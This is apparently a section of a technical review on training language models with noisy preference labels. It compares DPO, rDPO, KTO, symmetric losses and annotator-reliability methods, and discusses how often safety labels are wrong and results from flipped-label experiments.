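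*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) applies the same idea to preference pairs. Its method, SymPO, replaces DPO's −log σ(m) with a symmetric loss such as 1 − σ(m). Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues prove that random label flips don't change which of two reward functions has the lower average symmetric loss. In a test on Anthropic HH with 40% of the labels flipped, SymPO with the sigmoid loss beat the reference responses 82.1% of the time, compared with 79.6% for DPO and 79.7% for rDPO, even though rDPO was given the true flip rate. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses on helpfulness rather than safety. The experiment didn't include KTO, so it is stronger evidence for symmetric losses than for KTO itself.

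### When the symmetry breaks

The argument requires equal weights. With different weights, the average downward push on a truly undesirable response is proportional to (1 − ε)λ_U − ελ_D, which can become negative. Suppose a dataset has 125 responses marked desirable and 875 marked undesirable. The recommended range allows λ_D to be 10.5 when λ_U is 1. If 10% of all labels are wrong, the push is 0.9 − 1.05 = −0.15, and training makes truly undesirable responses *more* probable on average. This happens because about 97 of the 125 "desirable" responses are really undesirable, and each counts 10.5 times as much as a response marked undesirable.

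The weights suggested for toxicity do less harm at this flip rate. With λ_D = 1, λ_U = 1.5 and 10% of labels wrong, the pushes are 0.75 on desirable responses and 1.25 on undesirable ones. Both are still in the right direction, but the push on undesirable responses is about 1.67 times as strong as the other, instead of the intended 1.5.

Flip rates can also differ between the two labels. If annotators overlook 20% of unsafe responses but never mark a safe one as unsafe, the average push on unsafe responses falls to 60% of what it would be with clean labels, while the push on safe ones stays the same. Raising λ_U to 1.5 would restore the balance exactly, but a developer would need to know the error rates to choose that number. Pairwise methods have an advantage here because swapping the order of the two responses reverses the label. Nishimori and colleagues prove that this makes one-sided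 noise in pairs equivalent to noise with a single flip rate. The result doesn't carry over to KTO, which labels each response on its own.

Label errors that depend on the prompt change the balance between topics. With the earlier error rates of 2% on bomb recipes and 40% on profanity, the learning signal would keep 96% of its strength on bomb recipes and 20% on profanity, and both would still point in the right direction. At a 60% error rate, the signal would reverse, as it does for DPO and rDPO.

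A symmetric loss also discards information about how strong a preference is. Nishimori and colleagues show that such losses preserve the ranking of responses but can't recover the size of the rewards. For KTO with equal weights, the average loss is lowest at the largest possible u both for a response that 55% of people approve of and for one that 95% approve of. The average update is smaller for the first response, but it always increases u.

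### Contradictory preferences

Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove a result about annotators who disagree. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a and b, and a share p of the comparisons, more than half, favor a. If

p^(1/β) π_ref(a | x) < (1 − p)^(1/β) π_ref(b | x)

then the best DPO model still gives b the higher probability. A KTO update makes a more probable relative to b, provided that λ_D equals λ_U and z0 stays fixed during the update.

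For example, suppose the reference model gives a refusal, a, 1% of the time and shoplifting tips, b, 99% of the time. If 60% of labels favor the refusal and β is 0.1, DPO multiplies the refusal's odds by (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58, so its best model refuses about 37% of the time. If 80% of labels favor the refusal, the multiplier is about a million and the model refuses nearly always.

The theorem compares DPO's final policy with the direction of KTO's updates. DPO's first updates in this example also favor the refusal, and its implicit reward still ranks the refusal first at the end. DPO stops at 37% because the RLHF objective is designed to keep the policy model close to the reference model. Whether this is a failure depends on how much the developer trusts the reference model.

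With z0 fixed, the KTO loss keeps falling as the majority's choice becomes more probable, even if the majority is only 51%. This may suit safety labels with random errors but is less suitable when people honestly disagree. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that always siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

The theorem's guarantee also depends on its condition on the weights, so it doesn't carry over to the setting suggested for toxicity prevention. If λ_U is 2 and λ_D stays at 1 in the example with 60% agreement, as the advice on toxicity would permit, every comparison pushes harder against its losing response. Since even the refusal loses 40% of the time, the net push on both responses is downward. Because the refusal starts at only 1%, the first update makes it less probable relative to the tips.

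### Removing the reference point or changing the curve

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the parts of the loss by changing them one at a time. They trained Zephyr-β-SFT, which had already been through SFT, for one pass over UltraFeedback. The table gives scores on GSM8K (school mathematics), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and AlpacaEval 2 (instruction following, judged by GPT-4 Turbo).

| Loss | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
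|---|---|---|---|
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5 |
| KTO with z0 set to 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO with log σ(u) as the value | 42.5 | 43.2 | 7.4 |
| KTO with u itself as the value | 42.0 | 6.1 | 10.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 7.8 |

Setting the reference point to zero lowered the reasoning scores by about four points. Changing the curve to log σ(u), which gives contradictory labels nearly full weight, hurt performance more, and KTO then scored about the same as DPO on all three tests. This suggests that most of KTO's advantage here came from its gradient, which shrinks on both sides of the reference point.

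When the value is u itself and the weights are equal, the loss is symmetric, so random flips leave the average direction of its gradient unchanged. But the gradient never fades, and the reasoning score collapsed to 6.1, so symmetry alone is evidently not enough to make a good loss. Nishimori and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they trained a small model to compare images of digits. With clean labels, their linear symmetric loss reached 77.7% accuracy, compared with 91.2% for the sigmoid loss.

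Raising the weight λ_D from 1 to 1.33, which is within the recommended range, also lowered the BIG-Bench Hard score from 52.6 to 45.4, and lowering λ_D to 0.5 reduced the score to 30.5. None of these tests measured safety or varied the share of wrong labels, so they can't show which version would be best for noisy safety data.

Other researchers have replaced the estimated KL divergence with different baselines. In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) adapted KTO to a model that fills in many tokens in parallel instead of writing from left to right. They replaced z0 with the average implicit reward of the actual examples in the batch, which doesn't require mismatched combinations of prompts and responses. Compared with using no baseline, this raised the win rate against the original model by 5.3 to 9.3 percentage points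 across three settings.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposes two losses, one of which is equivalent, apart from a constant, to KTO on pairs with the reference point z0 fixed at zero. On each of four datasets, at least one of the two losses did better than both KTO and DPO. The comparison somewhat favors the new losses because it uses the better of the two for each dataset, but it suggests that a moving reference point isn't always necessary.

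### How much of the psychology KTO needs

Binary labels can work without any appeal to human psychology. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, the paper that introduced BCO, treat the problem as ordinary classification. Let a and b be β times the implicit rewards of a good and a bad response to the same prompt. Then

−log σ(a − b) < −log σ(a) − log σ(−b)

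The left side is the DPO loss, and the right side is the loss of a classifier that scores each response separately. Lowering the classifier's loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. The inequality still holds if we subtract the same number δ from both rewards, and the two sides are closest when δ = (a + b)/2.

This derivation gives a statistical reason for having a reference point, but it puts that point midway between good and bad responses instead of at the KL divergence. For the shoplifting pair, with β at 0.1, the midpoint is −0.1, which KTO's estimate can't match because the estimate is never negative. The derivation also applies to BCO's logarithmic loss, so it doesn't explain why KTO's fading gradient helps.

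In practice, KTO mostly lacks loss aversion, the best-known part of prospect theory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that in KTO a thumbs-down should produce a stronger gradient than a thumbs-up, but it lists default weights of 1 for both. The recommended balance, if anything, favors gains. The weights also depend on a response's label, not on whether its reward is above or below z0. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that a desirable response keeps the weight λ_D even while it counts as a loss, so the weights match prospect theory only once training has put every good response above z0 and every bad one below it.

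"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" gives another argument for modeling human value directly. Adding the same number to every reward for a prompt doesn't affect DPO, but it changes the values that KTO assigns if z0 is fixed. Fitting preferences therefore doesn't determine these values. The argument depends on z0 being fixed, because if z0 were the average reward for each prompt, it would shift by the same amount and the values wouldn't change.

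Ethayarajh and colleagues place KTO in a family of "human-aware losses", which compare an implicit reward with a reference point. This family also includes DPO and PPO. In their experiments, DPO and a simplified PPO did at least as well as two methods outside the family at every model size, but the gap was statistically significant only for models with at least 13 billion parameters. Because the four methods differ in many other ways, this comparison can't isolate the effect of resembling human judgment.

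Liu and colleagues, two of whom helped create KTO, later added the probability weighting that KTO leaves out. They limited how much each token's probability ratio could affect training and regularly updated the reference model. With these changes, training on existing responses worked as well as training on newly generated ones in their instruction-following tests, as long as the existing responses were already fairly probable under the reference model. They assumed, but didn't measure, that people misjudge the probabilities of text in the same way as those of monetary gambles.

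Ethayarajh and colleagues write that the value function for money is "almost certainly different" from the way people judge text. They leave open which curve and reference point would describe those judgments better, and how much these vary between people and subjects. Answering these questions would require measuring how people value responses, then testing whether a loss fitted to those measurements does better than one based on the logistic curve.

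## How often safety preference labels are wrong

Papers on noise-tolerant training often say that 20–40% of preference pairs are mislabeled, but most of the evidence for this figure measures disagreement rather than error, and little of it concerns safety. If the figure did hold for safety data, a developer using rDPO would need an ε of at least 0.2, and much of what DPO learns would be suspect.

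### Where the 20–40% figure comes from

*RE-PO* takes the range from Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. *ROPO* cites seven papers for it: Gao and colleagues' paper and the six that supply the figures in that paper's summary table. These citations therefore add no sources beyond those Gao and colleagues had already used.

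That table has one entry for human labels, 19–37%, which Gao and colleagues describe as the share of crowd workers' preferences that are noisy. The figures come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), in which 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared chatbots' answers to 80 questions on subjects such as writing, math and coding. Two people agreed 81% of the time when neither called a tie, and 63% when ties counted as votes. The 19% and 37% are therefore rates of disagreement. Nobody established which person was right, and Zheng and colleagues say that their study largely neglects safety.

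The other entries are for labels from language models and reward models. For example, the table's figure of about 28–30% for Anthropic HH is an error rate for AI-made labels, not for the human labels that researchers usually train on. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites two other papers to put the noise in HH itself above 25%.

### Why disagreement is not the same as error

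Bai and colleagues checked about 320 HH comparisons themselves and found that Anthropic researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, which they called poor. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about five percentage points. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their preference model did several points worse on it than on the full test set. The comparisons came from a test set that mixes helpfulness with red teaming, so there is no separate figure for safety.

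A disagreement rate of 37% fits at least three situations:

- The researchers are always right, and 37% of the crowdworkers' labels are wrong.
- Both groups make independent mistakes at the same rate e. They then disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), which equals 0.37 when e is about 0.25.
- Nobody makes mistakes, but opinion on every pair splits 75 to 25. Two people then disagree 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of the time.

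When annotators honestly disagree, the correct ε for rDPO is zero, because the Bradley-Terry model already allows for such differences. The agreement rate doesn't show whether a disagreement is honest or has another cause.

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) suggests that reversals can be much rarer than disagreements overall. In its study, trained in-house annotators and outside annotators judged the same 209 pairs. They agreed on 70% and gave opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. The prompts covered general knowledge, reasoning and math, so the ratio may differ for safety.

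Zheng and colleagues also showed GPT-4's explanation to people who had chosen differently. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases but were willing to change their vote in only 34%. Some of those changes probably corrected mistakes, though a fluent explanation can also persuade someone who was right.

Ji and colleagues report pairwise agreement on PKU-SafeRLHF among GPT-4, crowdworkers, quality controllers, the project manager and researchers. Agreement ranged from 82.3% (GPT-4 and crowdworkers) to 88.2% (the manager and researchers). Crowdworkers and researchers agreed 83.8% of the time. These rates are much higher than HH's, but the annotators saw GPT-4's recommended labels and analysis before they decided, so several people could have repeated a GPT-4 mistake and still agreed with one another.

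The inspection rules also put a rough limit on the error rate. GPT-4 checked 20% of the labels and returned any batch in which fewer than 80% passed. Human inspectors then required an 85% pass rate on a smaller sample, as did the researchers. A batch could therefore pass with about 15% of its labels not meeting the researchers' standards.

### Safety marks are more reliable than rankings

In *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier dataset from Peking University, crowdworkers agreed on 81.7% of safe-or-unsafe labels but only 60.9% of harmlessness rankings. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports 66.5% agreement on safety preferences when annotators judged safety and helpfulness separately, and 61.7% agreement when they had to combine the two into a single preference.

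The table converts these figures into error rates with the formula 2e(1 − e). The conversion counts honest differences of opinion as errors and misses mistakes that both sides share, so the rates are useful mainly for comparison.

| Judgment | Agreement | Error rate if mistakes are independent and equally common |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, safe or unsafe | 81.7% | 10% |
| BeaverTails, harmlessness ranking | 60.9% | 27% |
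| Safe RLHF, safety preference | 66.5% | 21% |
| Safe RLHF, combined preference | 61.7% | 26% |
| Anthropic HH, researchers and crowdworkers | 63% | 25% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, researchers and crowdworkers | 83.8% | 9% |

BeaverTails annotators agree less often on rankings than on safety marks, and chance doesn't explain the gap. About 55% of the responses are unsafe, so random marks in the same proportions would agree about 51% of the time, and random rankings 50%. Annotators saw the safety marks when they ranked the responses, and the rules put every safe response above every unsafe one. Most of the ranking disagreement must therefore be about pairs where both responses are safe or both are unsafe, which are harder to rank.

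Gao and colleagues cite experiments in which people found comparisons easier than absolute ratings. *SafeRBench* (2025), a benchmark for the safety of models' reasoning, uses comparisons to check risk levels because absolute scores are more subjective. Both points favor comparisons over graded scales, where one person's 6 can be another's 8. A yes-or-no question with written criteria leaves less room for such differences.

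Building preference pairs from safety marks on individual responses can make reversed labels rarer. If each mark has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a pair with one safe and one unsafe response is reversed only 1% of the time, because both marks must be wrong. A KTO dataset made from the same marks would have 10% of its labels wrong. The pairs would still contain another error that rDPO can't correct, since one wrong mark can make two unsafe responses look like a safe one and an unsafe one.

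### Labels made by language models

Language models now produce many safety labels, and they also disagree with each other. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that every pair of models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of BeaverTails samples, even when both models came from the same family. The paper argues that people would probably disagree more. BeaverTails' annotators disagreed on 18.3% of safety labels, which is within the models' range.

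Agreement between models and people depends on what they judge and how researchers combine the human votes. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, ten people judged each item against a stated safety rule. Their individual judgments matched the model-generated labels 88.1% of the time for the original queries but only 72.6% of the time for responses, which are what preference labels compare. *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, reports that GPT-4o's labels for responses matched the majority human vote 92.4% of the time. Taking the majority vote removes many individual mistakes.

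When a model and a human label a response differently, the model isn't always wrong. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether assistants support their users' control over their own decisions, 468 crowdworkers rated 900 responses. Ratings from OpenAI's o3 matched the average human rating more closely than individual workers' ratings matched the average of the others (agreement coefficients of 0.583 and 0.320). When the researchers read the cases where o3 and the workers differed, they tended to agree with o3.

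### Errors are not uniform random flips

What researchers have observed in real datasets fits the usual assumption of a single flip rate poorly.

Errors probably cluster by annotator. Bai and colleagues chose their regular workers for the quality and variety of their dialogues, and did not filter on whether their labels agreed with anyone else's. At the time, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data, or about 4% each on average. One worker with an unusual view of profanity could therefore skew thousands of pairs in the same direction.

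Annotator agreement also varies by harm category. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (2021) reports agreement as kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.50 for responses that offend the user, 0.36 for biased opinions and 0.24 for responses that overlook a risk to the user. These differences make a single ε for all categories hard to justify, although low agreement doesn't prove a high error rate.

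How close the two responses are in quality has the clearest effect on how often labels are wrong. In Zheng and colleagues' study, GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the two chatbots had similar win rates, and nearly 100% of the time when one was far better. Im and Li model this kind of noise with the Bradley-Terry formula, dividing the difference in rewards by a parameter ω that is larger when judgments are less certain. With ω at 2, the label is wrong 48% of the time for a reward difference of 0.2 and 12% of the time for a difference of 4, whereas flipping labels at a uniform rate would make the two error rates equal.

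The evidence on length comes from AI judges. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by adding a reworded copy of each answer's list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each rated the padded version as better in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%. These are old models, but the test shows how a judge can make the same mistake repeatedly.

### How RE-PO estimates each annotator's reliability

*RE-PO* (ICLR 2026) replaces the single flip rate with a reliability η_k for each annotator k, which is the probability that a label from that person is correct. The method learns η_k during training by expectation-maximization, alternating between estimating whether each label is correct and refitting the model to those estimates.

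Take the DPO version, in which the model gives the recorded preference a probability of p = σ(m). The first step computes the confidence w that the label is correct:

w = pη_k / [pη_k + (1 − p)(1 − η_k)]

The second step trains the policy model with w as a soft label, and updates the annotator's reliability to the average confidence in that person's labels:

L = −w log σ(m) − (1 − w) log σ(−m)

η_k = average of w over the labels from annotator k

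In practice, each batch moves η_k only a tenth of the way toward its new average. The main experiments start every annotator at 0.9.

Before training, p is 0.5 for every pair, so the confidence w in a label equals its annotator's reliability η_k. Suppose the model later favors a refusal by a margin of 4, but an annotator preferred the other response. The confidence in that label is 0.14 if the annotator's reliability is 0.9, and 0.03 if it is 0.6. Annotators who often contradict the model therefore lose reliability, and their later labels count for less.

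The weight on the usual DPO update is w − σ(m), which is 0.12 for the contradictory label from the more reliable annotator, compared with 0.98 under DPO. Because the algorithm recomputes w for every batch, this weight stays positive whenever η_k is above 0.5. A suspicious label therefore shrinks the update without reversing it, although *RE-PO* describes a low w as reversing it. With one annotator, the method amounts to the noisy-label likelihood that Chowdhury and colleagues rejected for rDPO, except that it learns the flip rate from the data.

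The paper proves that the estimates converge to the true reliabilities if the model's preference probabilities are already correct and aren't all 0.5. In a test with artificial noise, which used GPT-4o's labels as the ground truth, the estimates closely followed the true reliabilities. On MultiPref, which has 227 human annotators, most estimated reliabilities were near 1, but some were much lower. The low estimates persisted with starting values from 0.80 to 0.99 and with two different models.

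A low score still means only that an annotator disagrees with the model, which has learned from the other annotators. If most annotators overlook a type of harm, the one who catches it will look unreliable. *RE-PO* acknowledges that a badly misaligned starting model could lead the method to trust wrong labels. A single score per annotator also can't represent someone who labels weapons content carefully but profanity carelessly.

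RE-PO with the DPO loss raised the length-adjusted win rate of Llama-3-8B on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.7% to 41.1% after training on MultiPref. On data based on UltraFeedback, which doesn't identify annotators, the rate was 44.1%, compared with 40.8% for DPO and 37.3% for rDPO. The gain depends on the starting reliability. For Mistral-7B, it was 7.0 points at 0.9 but less than 3 points at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99. These results don't show that RE-PO makes models safer.

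### Choosing ε for a safety dataset

Developers shouldn't use a disagreement rate directly as ε. For HH, 0.37 would be justified only if the researchers were always right, and 0.25 only if every disagreement were a mistake. The 0.1 that Chowdhury and colleagues chose by validation is easier to defend, and trying 0.2 as well would show how much the choice matters. For PKU-SafeRLHF, 0.05 to 0.1 is reasonable, though shared reliance on GPT-4 could hide further errors. Pairs with one response marked safe and one marked unsafe probably need 0.02 or less. Erring low is better because an ε above the true rate can leave the rDPO loss without a minimum.

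A developer can get a better estimate by relabeling a sample. Several careful annotators could judge 300 random pairs, with ties allowed, and the developer would count a label as wrong only if the annotators clearly reversed it. Thirty reversals would give an estimated error rate of 10%, with a margin of error of about three points. Separate results for each harm category would show whether a single rate is reasonable for all of them, but each category would need its own sample of a similar size.

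Even an exact ε wouldn't predict how the trained model behaves. If the wrong labels all concern pairs of similar refusals, correcting them may change little, but the same number concentrated on one type of crime could teach the model to help with that crime. Some effects don't show up in a count of wrong labels. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of HH, trained models on several versions of the dataset and found that over-refusal could differ between demographic groups.

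## Experiments with deliberately flipped labels

Because nobody knows exactly which labels in a real dataset are wrong, researchers usually test a loss's robustness to label noise by taking preference pairs they trust, swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of them, and training on the result. The form of each loss suggests what results to expect.

### What the losses predict at a 20% flip rate

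The table extends the earlier comparison of update weights to KTO and SFT. It covers pairs for which the policy model already favors the better response by a margin of 2, when 20% of the labels on such pairs are flipped. The last column again gives the average push toward the better response. For cDPO and rDPO, ε equals the true flip rate.

| Method | Weight if the label is correct | Weight if the label is flipped | Average push |
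|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.119 | 0.881 | −0.081 |
| cDPO | −0.081 | 0.681 | −0.201 |
| rDPO | 0.453 | 1.214 | +0.119 |
| KTO, at u = 2 or −2 | 0.105 | 0.105 | +0.063 |
| SFT, at log-odds of 2 | 0.119 | 0.881 | −0.081 |

DPO's gradient has changed sign, so further training shrinks the margin. rDPO's gradient is the same as DPO's would be on clean labels. KTO gives both labels the same small weight, so the correct label, which is in the majority, determines the direction of the update.

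The SFT row assumes a model with only two possible responses that gives the safe one 88% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 2. These log-odds describe the response itself, whereas a DPO margin measures a change from the reference model. In the KTO row, u compares a single response with the reference point z0, so it isn't a margin either. If the two responses in a pair are equally far from z0 on opposite sides, a margin of 2 corresponds to u = 1 for one and u = −1 for the other. KTO's weight is then 0.197 and its average push is +0.118. The sign of this push can be compared directly with DPO's, but its size can't, because the two methods need different learning rates.

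With unlimited data, DPO's margin settles at a positive value, so a negative push does not make it prefer the worse response. The margin settles at 1.39 with 20% of labels flipped and 0.41 with 40% flipped. For cDPO, the corresponding values are 0.75 and 0.08. If DPO's rankings become much less accurate in an experiment, the average push can't be the whole explanation.

### Why one pass can be enough to memorize a flip

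The average also hides what happens to each individual pair. Let d be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability minus the gradient of the rejected one's. If pair i has weight w, a small step of plain gradient descent with learning rate s changes the margin of any pair k by about

s β² w (d_i · d_k)

For pair i itself, the product is ‖d_i‖², which can't be negative, so the step moves the model toward that pair's label even if the label is wrong. Later updates on other pairs can undo this only if their gradients overlap with d_i. In a small model, the gradients overlap a good deal because there are few independent directions, so updates on the correctly labeled majority undo most of the error. A model with billions of weights has room for thousands of nearly perpendicular gradients, so one update on a flipped pair can have a lasting effect.

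The training loss won't show this, because during a single pass the model computes its loss on each pair before learning from that pair. A researcher would have to measure the margins of the flipped pairs again after training.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *PORT* that DPO tends to memorize flipped labels late in training. In their analysis, this phase starts when ε exceeds the average of σ(−m) over clean pairs, which is also when DPO's average push turns negative. They don't measure memorization in a single pass, but one test is suggestive. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, with DPO on 128 pairs from Anthropic HH for 30 steps. The loss fell about equally fast on pairs whose responses the model could already tell apart and on pairs whose responses it could not. The labels matched an independent reward model's rankings on 83% of the first group but only 59% of the second,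 so DPO fit doubtful labels about as fast as good ones.

### The original test of rDPO

Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO on film reviews in 2024. They used the first 20 tokens of IMDb reviews as prompts and had gpt2-large, an older and fairly small model, write four continuations of each. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, scoring positive reviews near 1. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, flipped 40% of the labels, and trained on 10,000 pairs for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs each.

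| Training | Average reward after 200 steps | After 400 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| rDPO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

DPO, cDPO and rDPO rank in the order that the average pushes predict. DPO's score of 0.88 has a standard deviation of 0.32, almost exactly what we'd see if 88% of the reviews scored 1 and 12% scored 0. So DPO probably got the sentiment right in most reviews and entirely wrong in roughly one in eight.

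DPO's lowest score came after 400 steps, or 6,400 pairs. This is less than one pass through the data, so training repeatedly on the same flipped pair is unlikely to be the cause. But each prompt's four reviews yield up to six pairs, so the model could have trained on the same review several times, and the experiment can't distinguish memorization from ordinary instability.

The flipped labels were easy to correct for in this task. One property, sentiment, determined every true label, so the correct labels on thousands of other pairs all supported the same preference. The flips were also uniform, as the theory assumes.

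Chowdhury and colleagues then used Anthropic HH without flipping any labels. They compared each trained model's responses with the dataset's chosen ones and reported the improvement in win rate over the SFT model. For Llama-2-7B, the improvement was 51.2% with rDPO at its tuned ε of 0.1, 45.8% with DPO, and 39.2% with cDPO at the same ε. For gpt2-large, the figures were 24.3%, 22.2% and 18.3%. Different language models judged the Llama-2-7B and gpt2-large responses. The task was to give a helpful answer, so the results are only weak evidence about safety.

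They are also weak evidence that rDPO corrected mistakes in HH. With ε at 0.1, the weight on a pair at the start of training is 0.4 under cDPO, 0.5 under DPO and 0.625 under rDPO. The methods' results rank in the same order, so some of rDPO's gain may have come from giving every pair more weight. A DPO run with a higher learning rate would have helped rule this out.

### From 10% to 40% flips on dialogue data

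Kong, Xu and colleagues, in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences* (2024), varied the flip rate and tried a harder dataset. They trained Llama2-7B and phi-2, a smaller model from Microsoft, on Golden HH, a version of Anthropic HH in which higher-quality text replaces the original chosen responses. They also trained phi-2 on OASST1, a collection of dialogues that volunteers wrote and ranked.

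Kong and colleagues report reward accuracy. The term usually means the share of held-out pairs that the implicit rewards rank correctly, but they describe it as a win rate of the model's own responses against the chosen ones. Their scores fit the usual meaning better, because they approach 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, as the labels become closer to random.

| Model and dataset | Method | 10% flips | 20% | 30% | 40% |
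|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, Golden HH | DPO | 92.5% | 82.6% | 68.5% | 53.2% |
| | cDPO | 96.0% | 90.9% | 83.2% | 65.6% |
| | rDPO | 96.7% | 95.2% | 93.9% | 90.5% |
| phi-2, Golden HH | DPO | 93.2% | 85.6% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| | cDPO | 97.2% | 92.6% | 81.1% | 66.7% |
| | rDPO | 96.5% | 95.7% | 93.3% | 84.6% |
| phi-2, OASST1 | DPO | 66.9% | 62.6% | 58.4% | 52.4% |
| | cDPO | 67.3% | 61.4% | 54.9% | 49.2% |
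| | rDPO | 64.0% | 59.5% | 56.5% | 45.2% |

On Golden HH, rDPO is far ahead at high flip rates. With 40% of labels flipped, it beats DPO by 37 points with Llama2-7B and by 30 with phi-2. With 10% flipped, it leads DPO by only three or four points, and cDPO does about as well as rDPO. With 654 test pairs, the sampling error on a score of 96% is about 0.8 points, so the differences between cDPO and rDPO at the 10% rate mean little.

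On OASST1, however, rDPO scores below plain DPO at every flip rate. At a 40% flip rate it scores 45.2%, which is worse than guessing, and the sampling error of about 1.6 points is too small to explain the shortfall.

The average pushes don't predict DPO's collapse on Golden HH or cDPO's clear lead over DPO. Memorization could plausibly explain both. The chosen responses in Golden HH share a general quality advantage, which a model can learn from all the pairs together. With 40% of labels flipped, DPO stops increasing the margin from this shared advantage at 0.41, but it can keep fitting the quirks of individual pairs, including the flipped ones. On new pairs, what it learned from those quirks acts like random noise. If that noise had a standard deviation of 1, a shared margin of 0.41 would rank 66% of new pairs correctly, compared with 99% for the margin of 2.2 that DPO can reach with 10%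 of labels flipped.

cDPO limits the margin even for a pair that the model fits individually, so it memorizes less. rDPO doesn't have this limit, but its shared margin keeps growing too, and on Golden HH that seems to matter more. On OASST1 the shared difference is probably weaker, as even the best of the three methods reaches only 67% at 10% flips. With ε at 0.4, every pair has an rDPO weight between 2 and 3 whatever its margin, so the model keeps pushing hard on individual labels with little common signal to offset the mistakes. Kong and colleagues don't test these explanations.

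They also tested PPO with a separate reward model, whose accuracy on Golden HH fell from 96.6% at 10% flips to 86.3% at 40%, a much smaller drop than DPO's. This fits the earlier suggestion that a separate reward model underfits its data and so learns fewer of its mistakes. But accurate rankings don't guarantee good responses. In the film-review experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues' PPO model trained on flipped labels averaged 0.78, below DPO's 0.88.

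Kong and colleagues proposed a method for repairing the labels before training. It trains a helper model on about 50 pairs known to be correct, then compares how improbable the chosen and rejected responses are under that model. It swaps the labels of pairs that look reversed and retrains the helper on the clearest cases. With 40% of labels flipped, DPO on the repaired data scored 94.9% with Llama2-7B on Golden HH and 68.5% with phi-2 on OASST1, well above rDPO in both cases. The score depends on the number of clean pairs. In a separate test on Golden HH, also with 40% of labels flipped, it was 81.4% with 10 clean pairs and 95.4% with 50.

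### Why some preferences survive more noise

Im and Li's theory would lead us to expect the gap between Golden HH and OASST1. It describes how well a model ranks new pairs after a limited amount of training on data with flipped labels, and it covers DPO, IPO and SLiC (whose loss stops increasing the margin once it reaches 1). If the model's internal vectors for the two kinds of prompt form tight and well-separated clusters, and there are enough examples, the error stays close to zero until the flip rate nears 50%. If the clusters are loose or close together, the number of examples needed to stay accurate grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)². The same factor appears in the data requirement for rDPO, so noise increases the amount of data needed for ordinary DPO as well.

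Im and Li first checked the theory with artificial vectors and a linear model, using 200 to 2,000 examples. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for two passes over datasets of statements that do or do not express a particular attitude. They raised the flip rate from 0 to 50% in steps of five percentage points and averaged the results over ten runs.

The results are curves without tabulated scores, and they show a clear difference between two datasets. On the dataset about willingness to make acausal trades (bargains with agents that one can't communicate with), the model separated the two kinds of statement well, and accuracy held up to a fairly high flip rate. On the dataset about desire to remove safety precautions, the model separated them less well, and accuracy began a nearly linear decline at a much lower flip rate. DPO, IPO and SLiC all showed this pattern.

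Separation depends on the model as well as the data. On the safety-precautions dataset, the distance between the average vectors for the two kinds of statement was 3.3 for Llama-3.2-3B, 5.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and 7.2 for the instruction-tuned version of the 8B model. Robustness to flipped labels increased in the same order. A developer could therefore measure this distance before training to judge whether a noise-tolerant loss is worth using. Im and Li recommend such a loss for poorly separated data, and suggest Dr. DPO, which gives less weight to pairs whose labels contradict the model. The OASST1 results count against choosing rDPO for this purpose, since it did worst on what was probably the less separable dataset.

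Im and Li measured how models ranked fixed answers. A model can keep ranking a refusal first while becoming more likely to write harmful text.

### Flipped labels and safety scores

Zhu and colleagues ran a test closer to safety, training models on the harmlessness part of Anthropic HH and using a classifier to measure the share of safe responses. The flip rate appears to have been 30%, since DPO's scores match those in another of their tests at that rate. They also flipped 30% of the labels in AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and scored responses with a large reward model treated as ground truth. Zero on that scale is the model's average score before training, and each figure is the mean of three runs.

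| Method | AlpacaFarm reward, LLaMA2-7B | AlpacaFarm reward, Qwen3-4B | Safe responses after training on HH |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.66 | 2.18 | 42% |
| cDPO | 3.18 | 2.38 | 48% |
| rDPO | 3.30 | 2.60 | 49% |
| Dr. DPO | 3.39 | 2.69 | 50% |
| PORT | 3.82 | 2.98 | 55% |

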